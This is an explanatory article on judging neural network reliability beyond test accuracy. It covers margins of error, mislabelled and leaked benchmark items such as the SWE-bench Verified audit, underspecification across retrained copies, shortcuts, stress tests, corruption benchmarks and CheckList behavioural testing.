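# How to assess the reliability of neural networks beyond test accuracy

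## What test accuracy measures and what reliability adds

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task, such as transcribing speech or flagging suspicious payments, from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers usually summarize its quality by its test accuracy, the share of correct outputs on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. Reliability is a broader property, the degree to which a system keeps doing what its users require under the conditions of its use, and a network can have high test accuracy without being reliable.

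ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, defines a neural network as a set of simple processing elements joined by weighted links. In the usual design, each element multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier elements by the weights of their links, adds the results and applies a non-linear function to the sum. The simplest such function is a threshold. The result is the element's activation. Elements are usually arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, each later layer processes the activations of the one before, and the last produces the output, such as a score for every possible label. Without the non-linear step, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so the extra layers would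 add nothing.

A network's weights start at random values, and training adjusts them. A training program compares the network's output on an example with the correct label, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes that change. It repeats this many times across the whole training set, without anyone writing a rule for recognising, say, a cat.

A good fit to the training examples is, by itself, weak evidence that a network will perform well on new data. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a survey written for philosophers, note that a deep network will fit white noise closely in training and then fail on new samples of it. Developers therefore split their data. They fit the weights on a training set, use a validation set to choose among candidate networks, and leave the test set unseen until the choice is final. If a developer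 adjusts the network after seeing test results, its score on the same test set tends to overstate how well it will do on new data. Strictly speaking, a test set can be used only once, and the examples set aside for it can't be used for training.

### What the number estimates

The statistical argument for trusting the test score assumes a probability distribution P over pairs of inputs and correct labels, such as emails and the labels "spam" and "not spam". It also assumes that the test examples and the inputs the network will receive later are all drawn independently from P, so no draw influences another. The network's expected accuracy is the probability that it labels a new draw from P correctly. The test score is an unbiased estimate of that probability, so the differences between the score and the true probability average out to zero over many possible test sets.

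The likely sampling error in a test score depends on the size of the test set. For a network with accuracy *p* and a test set of *n* examples, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A score of 95% on 10,000 images has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the conventional 95% margin of plus or minus 0.43 points. Because the margin is inversely proportional to √*n*, the same score on 200 questions has a margin of about 3 points. About 95 in 100 test sets would give a score within the margin of the network's true accuracy, but the score alone can't show whether a particular test set is one of them.

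*New Report* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that evaluators often fail to separate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions of a benchmark, a test set that many developers share, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions. The square-root formula gives valid margins of error for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of the language models that NIST compared may differ significantly on the benchmark questions but not on the wider set, so a lead on a leaderboard can be real and still not carry over to similar questions outside the benchmark.

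The 95% therefore estimates average accuracy on inputs from the same source as the test set, which is useful but less than people tend to read into it. Suppose the images show road signs, and one sign appears in one of every thousand. The test set holds about ten images of that sign, and a network that misreads them all loses only 0.1 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The score also weighs all mistakes equally, so confusing two neighbouring speed limits counts as much as reading a stop sign as a parking sign. If the mix of inputs in use (the operational profile) differs from the mix in the test set, the average changes. The relation between inputs and labels can also change. Grote and colleagues give the example of Covid-19, where many early symptoms lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. The score then estimates the wrong quantity, and a bigger test set of the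 old kind won't correct it. Two networks with equal scores can also behave differently on inputs from other sources, which researchers call underspecification.

The chance that a single answer is right can differ from the network's average accuracy. A network that averages 95% may be nearly certain to be right on clear images and close to guessing on blurred ones. NIST gives an example from language models, which averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. Despite the similar averages, results on the table problems were steadier for each individual question but varied more from one question to the next than results on the arguments.

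### Wrong labels and leaked answers

All of this assumes that the labels are correct and that the network was not trained on the test examples, but both assumptions are fairly often false.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged doubtful labels, and five paid workers checked each one, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. The paper estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, including 2,916 of 50,000, nearly 6%, in the validation set of the photograph collection ImageNet. CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 small test pictures, had only 54 errors. These still amount to 0.54 points, more than the 0.43-point sampling margin, and label errors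 do not average out as a test set grows. However, the 54 should be read with care, because the workers reached no majority on 32 of them and settled on a different label for only 18.

Correcting the wrong labels in the existing test sets did not change the networks' rankings. On the mislabelled items, however, larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones. With enough such items, accuracy measured against the original labels would favour the worse network. On ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues found that a 6% rise in the prevalence of mislabelled items would put a small network, ResNet-18, ahead of the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

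Label noise can also hide real failures. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, describe a life cycle in which scores on a benchmark climb to 90 or 95%, researchers blame the remaining errors on bad labels, and everyone moves to a harder benchmark. To check those errors, they gave samples from fifteen such benchmarks to several leading language models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. Some answer keys were plainly wrong, such as one that gave 2 as the number of bags you have when you have 14 bags of cookies. On most of the benchmarks, faults like this caused more than half of the apparent failures. But even after the clean-up, no model of January 2025 reached 100% on most of the tasks. Most models answered incorrectly when asked whether "it" meant the pen or the coffee in a question about someone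 who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets doing so because "it" got full of ink.

Benchmarks can also inherit wrong labels from older benchmarks. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 language models on seven benchmarks and checked whether stronger models matched the answer key for each question more or less often than weaker ones. If stronger models match it less often, the key is probably wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, although this was judged against a consensus that another language model compiled. Some of the errors came unchanged from older benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Skywork-Reward V2, a model that grades other models' answers, matched the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. Its training data may have included the answer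 key, or its makers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but the response data can't separate the two explanations.

Leaked test items of this kind, usually called contamination, and faulty marking both affected SWE-bench Verified, for a time a standard measure of programming skill. The benchmark consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and the description of an issue and writes a repair, which is then checked by hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after expert engineers had screened 1,699 candidate tasks with three reviewers per task, and withdrew its support for the benchmark in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of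 them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one task rejects any repair that lacks a function named get_annotation, a name the model has no way to know. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out.

The auditors had picked tasks that models fail, so the 59.4% does not extend to the other 362. Even if all of those were sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, would be defective. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, now rates it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, having earlier put the error rate at 5 to 10%. If 16% of the tasks are defective, a flawless programmer with no inside knowledge might score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

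Some models had prior knowledge of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them it recalled which software version had introduced a parameter that the task description did not call for. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce either the reference fix or exact wording from the problem for certain tasks. The audit doesn't establish how many points the models gained from this memory. The published score therefore combines the effect of over-strict tests, which lower it, with that of leaked answers, which raise it.

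OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they check so little that incomplete repairs pass. Keeping the test data away from developers is an obvious remedy for leakage, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme of July 2026 that does this. However, secrecy doesn't fix wrong labels, and it prevents outsiders from correcting them.

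### Definitions of reliability

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, gives the engineering definition of reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time interval and under given conditions. This definition does not mention accuracy. The interval can be hours, operating cycles or distance travelled. A companion entry, *reliability, &lt;measure&gt;*, defines the measure R(t₁, t₂) as the probability of performing as required from time t₁ to time t₂.

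The definition requires a stated requirement, duration and set of conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue similarly in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability for AI means little without a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. When test accuracy is the measure, the default requirement is to match the label, the conditions are inputs like those in the test set, and the duration is unspecified. For systems that produce written reasoning, Pan and colleagues propose a much stricter standard, under which a right answer after invalid reasoning counts as a failure and declining to answer for lack of support counts as a success. A user who needs only the answer may well not accept that a right answer can count as a failure.

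Machine learning researchers use "reliability" in at least two ways. Classical learning theory, as Grote and colleagues present it, identifies reliability with accuracy on the training distribution, so the test score already measures it. Vendrow and colleagues call a model reliable on a category of tasks if it always, or nearly always, answers clear questions in that category correctly. This standard is stricter but still based on counting correct answers. Researchers at Princeton call accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and apply twelve separate reliability metrics to AI agents. Philosophers consider when a person is justified in believing the output. In reliabilist theories, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Computational reliabilism extends this idea to computer output, where a history of correct results justifies trust, with support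 from formal checks, tests under varied conditions and expert judgement.

These definitions agree on easy cases. A harder case is a network that always makes the same mistake and whose owners know this. For example, it might always name the first event when asked which of two events came second. Vendrow and colleagues found that several models did this over 85% of the time.

The network's accuracy on such questions is zero, but if they make up 1% of the test set, its overall score can still be 99%. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under varied circumstances. Read literally, this definition makes the network robust here, since rewording the question doesn't change its performance. Safety depends on the consequences of the answer. A wrong date in a pub quiz endangers nobody, while reversing the order of two drug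 doses might. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues) accordingly lists reliability and safety as separate attributes of dependability.

The network is not reliable if the requirement is a correct answer, and the engineer, Vendrow and colleagues and the reliabilist philosopher would all agree. Everyday speech would call it "reliably wrong", but "reliably" there means "predictably". Predictable errors are easier to handle, because the owners can swap the two answers automatically or exclude such questions from the stated conditions of use. The system as a whole then becomes reliable on the questions that remain, without changing any of the network's weights. Neither fix would work for a network that fails on a random tenth of its inputs. Trustworthiness is broader than reliability. NIST treats validity and reliability as its base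 and adds other qualities, including safety, transparency and fairness. Owners who publish the flaw therefore offer a more trustworthy system than owners who hide it, even if the networks are identical.

The hard case assumes that the owners know about the flaw. They could find it more easily in a symbolic system, a program that stores facts and rules explicitly and derives conclusions by stated inference steps, because they could look up the rule that picks the first event. Pan and colleagues note that the inference rules of older expert systems were open to inspection.

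## Why equally accurate networks can behave differently

Testing one neural network may not reveal how another will behave, even if the same program trained both on the same examples and both reached the same test accuracy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed this for image recognition, medical prediction and language tasks, and attributed it to underspecification.

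### What training leaves open

A training procedure can return any function *f* from some class F, for instance everything that one architecture can compute with different weights. The risk of *f* is its expected loss on the distribution P that the training data come from:

R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)]

Here ℓ measures how wrong the output *f*(X) is when the correct label is Y. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is one minus the expected accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the set of functions whose risk is close to the lowest the procedure can reach. They call the procedure underspecified if it could return many different members of F*, but they set no threshold for "close" or "many". In practice, they train a network several times, check that the held-out scores are nearly equal, and see whether the trained networks behave differently on other tests.

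Underspecification matters when members of F* treat unfamiliar inputs differently, because a developer can't tell from the held-out score alone which kind of network training produced. It does no harm if every member behaves the same way on the inputs that occur in use.

The same thing happens in a much simpler model with only two unknowns. In a standard epidemic model, infection spreads at a rate β and people stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a ten-day infection gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with a two-day infection. Both fit the early data equally well, but the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the ten-day infection and under 5% with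 the two-day infection. In their own simulation, D'Amour and colleagues found that the arbitrary starting value of D determined which pair of values the fitting program returned. A neural network has far more unknowns, and often more weights than training examples.

### Shortcuts and structural mismatch

Networks can also fail outside the test set because the training data make the wrong behaviour accurate. Every well-trained network will then fail in much the same way, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. In their example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the ink predicted cancer very well in the training photographs. It is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. The ink would be missing in a clinic that uses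 the network to help make the diagnosis, because doctors would not yet have judged the lesion.

The doctors may have used information that isn't in the photograph, such as the patient's history. In that case, the ink adds information that the rest of the image lacks, and the most accurate network on this data has to use it. The developer then needs different data, such as photographs without ink or from clinics that use ink differently, because retraining on the same data won't help.

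Other shortcuts aren't needed for high test accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, Google's 2018 language model, from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They then fine-tuned each version 20 times, which means they trained it further on a narrower task, in this case working out whom a pronoun refers to. The 100 resulting networks had test accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers next gave them sentences in which the wording shows, without any need for stereotypes, whether a pronoun refers to a person described by profession or to somebody else. For each network, they measured how much its answers depended on the pronoun's gender and correlated this with the share of women in each profession. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, a spread about as wide as the 0.31 to 0.55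 found in earlier work on quite different types of model. The correlation had almost no relation to test accuracy, so a developer could choose a network that relies less on the stereotype with little or no loss of accuracy.

Retraining a network several times can help show why it does worse on new inputs. If all the copies lose about the same amount of accuracy, the data are the more likely cause. If the losses vary widely between copies, the training procedure has not determined how the network behaves on those inputs.

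### Three kinds of stress test

A stress test checks one required behaviour that test accuracy doesn't check. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds.

A stratified test splits an ordinary test set by some feature, such as the patient's skin type, and compares the network's scores across the groups. It requires a record of that feature for each image but no new images. Rare groups may be too small to give a stable score.

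A shifted test measures average performance on inputs from a distribution that differs from P in a known way. The tester might add blur to the images, or collect new ones with a different camera.

In a contrastive test, the tester changes one aspect of a single example and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. This can expose patterns that an average hides. D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar test on a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. Hospitals run routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones at other hours for patients who need closer watching, so the hour of a test partly reflects how the ward works. The researchers moved the records to other times of day and, in a second version, also deleted blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The changes pushed many predictions across the alarm threshold in two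 networks that differed only in their random seed, and the affected predictions were mostly different in each network.

A network's score on one stress test is a weak predictor of its score on another. On the image and language tasks, D'Amour and colleagues found that their retrained networks' scores on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated.

### Fifty networks with the same score

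The clearest demonstration comes from D'Amour and colleagues, who trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. They started each copy from the same pretrained weights and varied the seed and how the new weights were initialised. They then tested all the networks on ImageNet-C, which applies artificial corruptions to the ImageNet validation pictures, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points. The ImageNet-C results use the corruptions at their highest strength.

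| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Underspecification explains the spread in the copies' scores, which is more than 20 times as large on the pixelated images as on the originals. It doesn't explain the drop from 75.9% to 19.7% on pixelated images, which affects all the copies. Chance in the choice of images can't account for the larger spread, because all the copies were tested on the same images and the standard error for a score of 19.7% on 50,000 images is about 0.18 points.

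A developer also could not have used ordinary test scores to pick the copies that cope best with pixelation, since the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on pixelated images was indistinguishable from zero. That is partly to be expected, because the 50 ordinary scores lie within a few tenths of a point of each other and much of their order is due to chance. D'Amour and colleagues calculated how much the copies would differ if errors fell on them at random. On the ordinary test set, random errors would produce at least the observed spread about 20% of the time (p = 0.203), so the ranking there may be mostly noise. On ObjectNet, they would do so only 0.2% of the time (p = 0.002), which suggests that some copies really are better than others, although the differences are small.

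Networks with equal accuracy can also give different answers for the same picture. Two ResNet-50 networks gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary ImageNet pictures on average, and to 51% of the ObjectNet pictures.

BiT is more accurate on every row, yet its spread on the contrast test is about 20 times its spread on ordinary images. So more data and a larger network did not remove the problem in 2020. This result doesn't show how large the spread is in the far bigger models of 2026.

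### Two medical cases

The medical results are weaker, and one of them is doubtful. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. They measured AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera, but it supplied only 287 test images, against 3,712 in the standard set, and a smaller test set produces more spread by chance. They therefore compared the two spreads with a test that allows for the error in each (z = 2.47, p = 0.007). Plots of two copies' confidence against how often they were right nearly matched for the four training cameras but clearly differed for the fifth.

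For skin conditions, the researchers again made ten copies and compared accuracy across skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). To test whether small group sizes explained the differences, they shuffled the skin-type labels among the images many times and recalculated the spread in accuracy. The observed spread was unremarkable for type II (p = 0.29, 437 images), type III (p = 0.54, 2,619 images) and type V (p = 0.42, 109 images). It stood out only for type IV (p = 0.03, 798 images).

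With four independent tests, the chance that at least one gives a p-value of 0.03 or lower by luck is about 11%. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *Accuracy on the Line*, noting that nobody corrected for the number of tests. D'Amour and colleagues describe their own analysis as exploratory. The retina result is decent evidence of underspecification, but the skin result does little more than justify repeating the test with more images.

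### When test accuracy does predict

A good deal of evidence also suggests that test accuracy is a useful guide to performance on new data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original recipe as closely as they could. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original instructions for checking labels. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the much older AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%.

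Later networks tended to lose slightly less accuracy on the new pictures than earlier ones, because each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. This is evidence against over-tuning to the ImageNet pictures that researchers had used to compare networks for almost a decade, which would have made later networks lose the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) attributed much of the drop to a bias in the replication. Recht and colleagues had matched the difficulty of old and new pictures using the share of workers who accepted an image's label, and their estimate of that share was biased. After correction, only about 3.6 of an original 11.7 points remained unexplained. The size of the drop is therefore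 an unreliable measure of how brittle the networks are, but the stable ranking is a separate finding.

Miller and colleagues extended that finding to more than 3,000 trained models and many more shifts. They plotted accuracy on shifted data against ordinary test accuracy, after transforming both with the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The R², the share of the variation the line explains, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. Changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it. Older methods such as nearest neighbours also fell on the line.

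They also give a simplified mathematical model in which such a line must appear. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with *d* dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between their centres by α and the width of the clouds by γ, and also moves the centres along a random direction. For any linear classifier that knows only the original data,

probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(original accuracy)

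With many dimensions, a random direction is almost sure to have little effect on any one classifier, so the error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 91.9% for one classifier and from 84.1% to 75.8% for another, so their ranking stays the same.

Under the model, the linear relationship should fail when, for example, someone designs a shift to target a particular network, as in an attack, or when noise has a different structure from the data. Miller and colleagues tested the second prediction on CIFAR-10. Noise of equal strength in every direction gave an R² of only 0.44, while noise with the same correlations between pixels as the images gave 0.93.

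The linear relation between test accuracy and accuracy on shifted data can also fail on real datasets. In a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on a new hospital. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the relation is sometimes negative. In those cases, choosing the network with the best test score means missing the one that is most accurate on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are parts of the input that have no bearing on the label, can make the relation negative. They proved that these conditions can force a linear classifier to have a large error on shifted data.

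### How both findings can hold

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the comparisons cover different ranges of accuracy. Recht and colleagues compared models whose ImageNet accuracy ran from 21% to 83%, while the 50 copies of ResNet-50 differ by a few tenths of a point. Even an R² of 0.98 leaves 2% of the variance unexplained, so a model's typical distance from the line is √0.02, or about 14%, of the standard deviation in shifted accuracy. If that standard deviation is 10 points across all the models, the typical distance is roughly 1.4 points. This hardly matters when choosing between AlexNet and a network that scores 26 points higher, but it can easily determine which of two networks 0.1 points apart performs better on shifted data.

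The kind of shift also matters. Changing the seed moved ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.2 points on ObjectNet, where Miller and colleagues also consider ordinary accuracy a fair predictor, but by 2.4 points on pixelated images. In the tissue images, the scatter remained even after they averaged each model over ten training runs, so the seed can't fully explain it. They see no clear contradiction between their results and those of D'Amour and colleagues, which seems right. Test accuracy is useful for discarding much weaker networks but not for choosing among the best ones, and a developer can't use it to predict how far the chosen network's accuracy will fall on a shift nobody has measured.

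A stress test result therefore applies only to the trained network that was tested, not to every network with the same architecture. A developer who retrains a network, even with the same code and data, should run the stress tests again.

### Five measures compared

Accuracy on shifted data is only one part of reliability. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) compared five measures across more than 500 models: ordinary accuracy, robustness to distribution shift, robustness to deliberate attack, calibration (the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right) and the ability to flag inputs that don't belong to the task. Each model either named animals in photographs from automatic cameras, classified land use from satellite images, or detected tumours in tissue images.

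Some training methods raise several scores together, which would make unrelated measures look related. Corso and colleagues therefore sorted the models into seven groups by training method and subtracted the group average from each score. Comparing every pair of the five measures on three tasks gave 30 R² values. Of these, 24 were below 0.2, and the highest was 0.37, between accuracy and calibration on the tumour task. Only calibration and robustness to shift were noticeably related on all three tasks, with R² values from 0.20 to 0.32.

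The low R² values between accuracy and robustness to shift, 0.02 to 0.07, are compatible with the near-perfect line for satellite images. Corso and colleagues define robustness as shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, and the division removes much of the linear relation between the two. When they plotted the two accuracies directly, they also saw the linear trend for the animal and satellite tasks. The other low figures support independence more directly, though Corso and colleagues warn that stronger relations might appear among much better or much worse models.

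Because these properties are independent, a developer can often improve one without damaging the rest. Starting from a pre-trained network improved several at once. A summary published by CSET, the Georgetown University policy research centre that funded the work, presents the properties as more independent than the paper does. According to the summary, training on altered copies of the images gives no clear gain in calibration. In the paper, the best models trained that way improved on all five measures, and calibration improved the most.

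CSET advises regulators not to treat reliability as a single property with a single test. Corso and colleagues combine their five measures into one score by taking a plain average, but they acknowledge that this loses detail. A network that scores 0.9 on four measures and zero under attack averages 0.72, the same as a network that scores 0.72 on all five.

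## Robustness to ordinary changes in the input

Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when conditions vary, so a claim of robustness is informative only if it specifies the changes in the input and the tolerated loss. For example, in *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about pictures, on MMBench, a multiple-choice test. Its accuracy was 88.4% with clean pictures. They then altered the pictures in 133 ways and counted any loss of more than a tenth of the original accuracy, here 8.8 points, as a severe failure. Under the 42 mildest alterations, the model lost at most 7.0 points, so it is robust to them by this standard, but it would not be if the tolerance were 5 points. Across all 133, it lost up to 26.3 points and failed severely on five.

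Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define the corruption robustness of a network *f* as

E[P(*f*(*c*(x)) = y)]

Here *c* is a corruption such as blur, y is the correct label, and the average weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world. Robustness to attack, the subject of the next section, depends on the worst change instead of the average one. They also define perturbation robustness, the probability that *f*(*ε*(x)) = *f*(x) for a slight change *ε*. This compares the network's new answer with its old one, so it needs no labels, but a network that gives every picture the same answer would get a perfect score.

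### Changes that should alter the answer

The task determines which changes to the input should change a network's answer. Noise, fog, a typing error or a paraphrase usually should not change it, but adding "not" to a film review or changing a number in a sum should change it predictably. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, gives the example of a phone with a smashed screen. An object classifier should still label it a phone, while a defect detector should report the damage.

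A network can also fail by not reacting to a relevant change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, after fine-tuning both to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. BERT's test accuracy was 91.1% and RoBERTa's was 91.3%. Yet RoBERTa was wrong on 78% of pairs in which an added word changed the meaning, as when "photographer" becomes "accredited photographer". When the only difference was that one question asked about someone's life before taking up a job and the other about their life after, BERT was wrong on every pair and RoBERTa on none.

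Efforts to make a network ignore irrelevant changes can also make it miss relevant ones. Spratling cites evidence that adversarial training can make image classifiers less sensitive to changes in which object is shown. A model can also seem robust because it hardly uses the input being changed. On MMMU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge with pictures, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with the pictures and about 24% without them. Corrupting the pictures slightly improved its score on average, but because the model relied so little on them, this isn't evidence that it interprets pictures well.

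### Corrupted images and new photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation set, each at five levels of severity, for a total of 75 altered versions. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy compression.

Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so the raw error rates for the two aren't comparable. The benchmark therefore divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet. If E(*s*, *c*) is the error rate for corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

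CE(*c*) = Σₛ E(*s*, *c*) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(*s*, *c*)

The mean corruption error (mCE) over the 15 types is the score usually reported, and lower is better. The relative corruption error subtracts each network's error rate on clean pictures before taking the ratio. Suppose a network misses 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of foggy pictures at the five levels, and AlexNet misses 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The network's corruption error for fog is 250/350, or 71%. If the clean error rates are 23.9% for the network and 43.5% for AlexNet, the relative corruption error is 130.5/132.5, or 98%. The network makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet in fog almost entirely because it makes fewer on clean pictures.

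Real results resemble the invented fog figures. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich reported an mCE of 76.7% for ResNet-50, compared with AlexNet's 100%, which is set by definition. But they found almost no change in relative robustness between the two generations of network.

The mCE gives every type of corruption, such as snow or compression, the same weight, so it matches the definition of corruption robustness only if all types are equally common in use. A developer who knows the operational profile should reweight them. It may also be unfair to expect the original answer at level 5, the highest severity. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out that level because the corruption often hides the object. The very low scores of the 50 ResNet-50 copies on pixelated and low-contrast images came from level 5, so part of their drop may reflect images that nobody could classify.

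Developers can also collect new data, as was done for ObjectNet. WILDS is a collection of datasets whose shifts arise in real use, such as a change of hospital, camera or year. Such data contain combinations of changes that a corruption program would miss, but they make the cause of a failure harder to find. If a network makes a new mistake when a picture is blurred, the blur must be the cause, whereas an ObjectNet photograph may differ from the training pictures in angle, background and lighting all at once.

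### Testing without knowing the right answer

Labelling new data is expensive, and sometimes nobody knows the right answer. Software engineers deal with this by metamorphic testing, which checks the relation between outputs rather than whether each output is correct. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of some number *x* can still check that a program returns the same value for *x* and π − *x*. Similarly, a network that compares two questions should give the same answer when their order is swapped. Swapping them changed BERT's answer on 4.4% of pairs and RoBERTa's on 2.2%. A network that gives the same wrong answer both times passes, so these tests can reveal errors but can't show that an answer is right.

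Ribeiro and colleagues combined such tests with ordinary labelled ones in CheckList, a method for testing language software. The tester lists the capabilities a task requires, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and writes up to three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer.
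- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer a certain way, or at least not the opposite way.

Some classifiers rate messages to airlines as positive, neutral or negative. To test how such a classifier handles negation, a tester can fill the template "I {negation} {verb} the {thing}" with two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service"). This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all of which should be rated negative. Google's commercial classifier failed 76.4% of the cases in a larger test built from this template.

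For the invariance tests, the tester takes real messages, which need no labels, and replaces a place name or swaps two neighbouring letters. A case fails only if the predicted label changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1. For the directional test, the tester adds "You are lame." to each message and fails the classifier if its score becomes more positive by more than 0.1.

The table gives the failure rates, in per cent, that Ribeiro and colleagues found for three commercial services in late 2019 and for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews.

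| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain emotive sentence ("I despised that aircraft") | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 7.2 |
| Place name swapped | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| Two letters swapped | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| Insult added | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 13.2 |

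These scores are historical, and they don't estimate how often the services erred in use, because the researchers published the tests with high failure rates and few customers write many sentences with the negation at the end. The suite is useful because it isolates faults. BERT, for example, was right on 91.5% of the ordinary test sentences that contained a negation but failed on 84.8% of those with the negation at the end.

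### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

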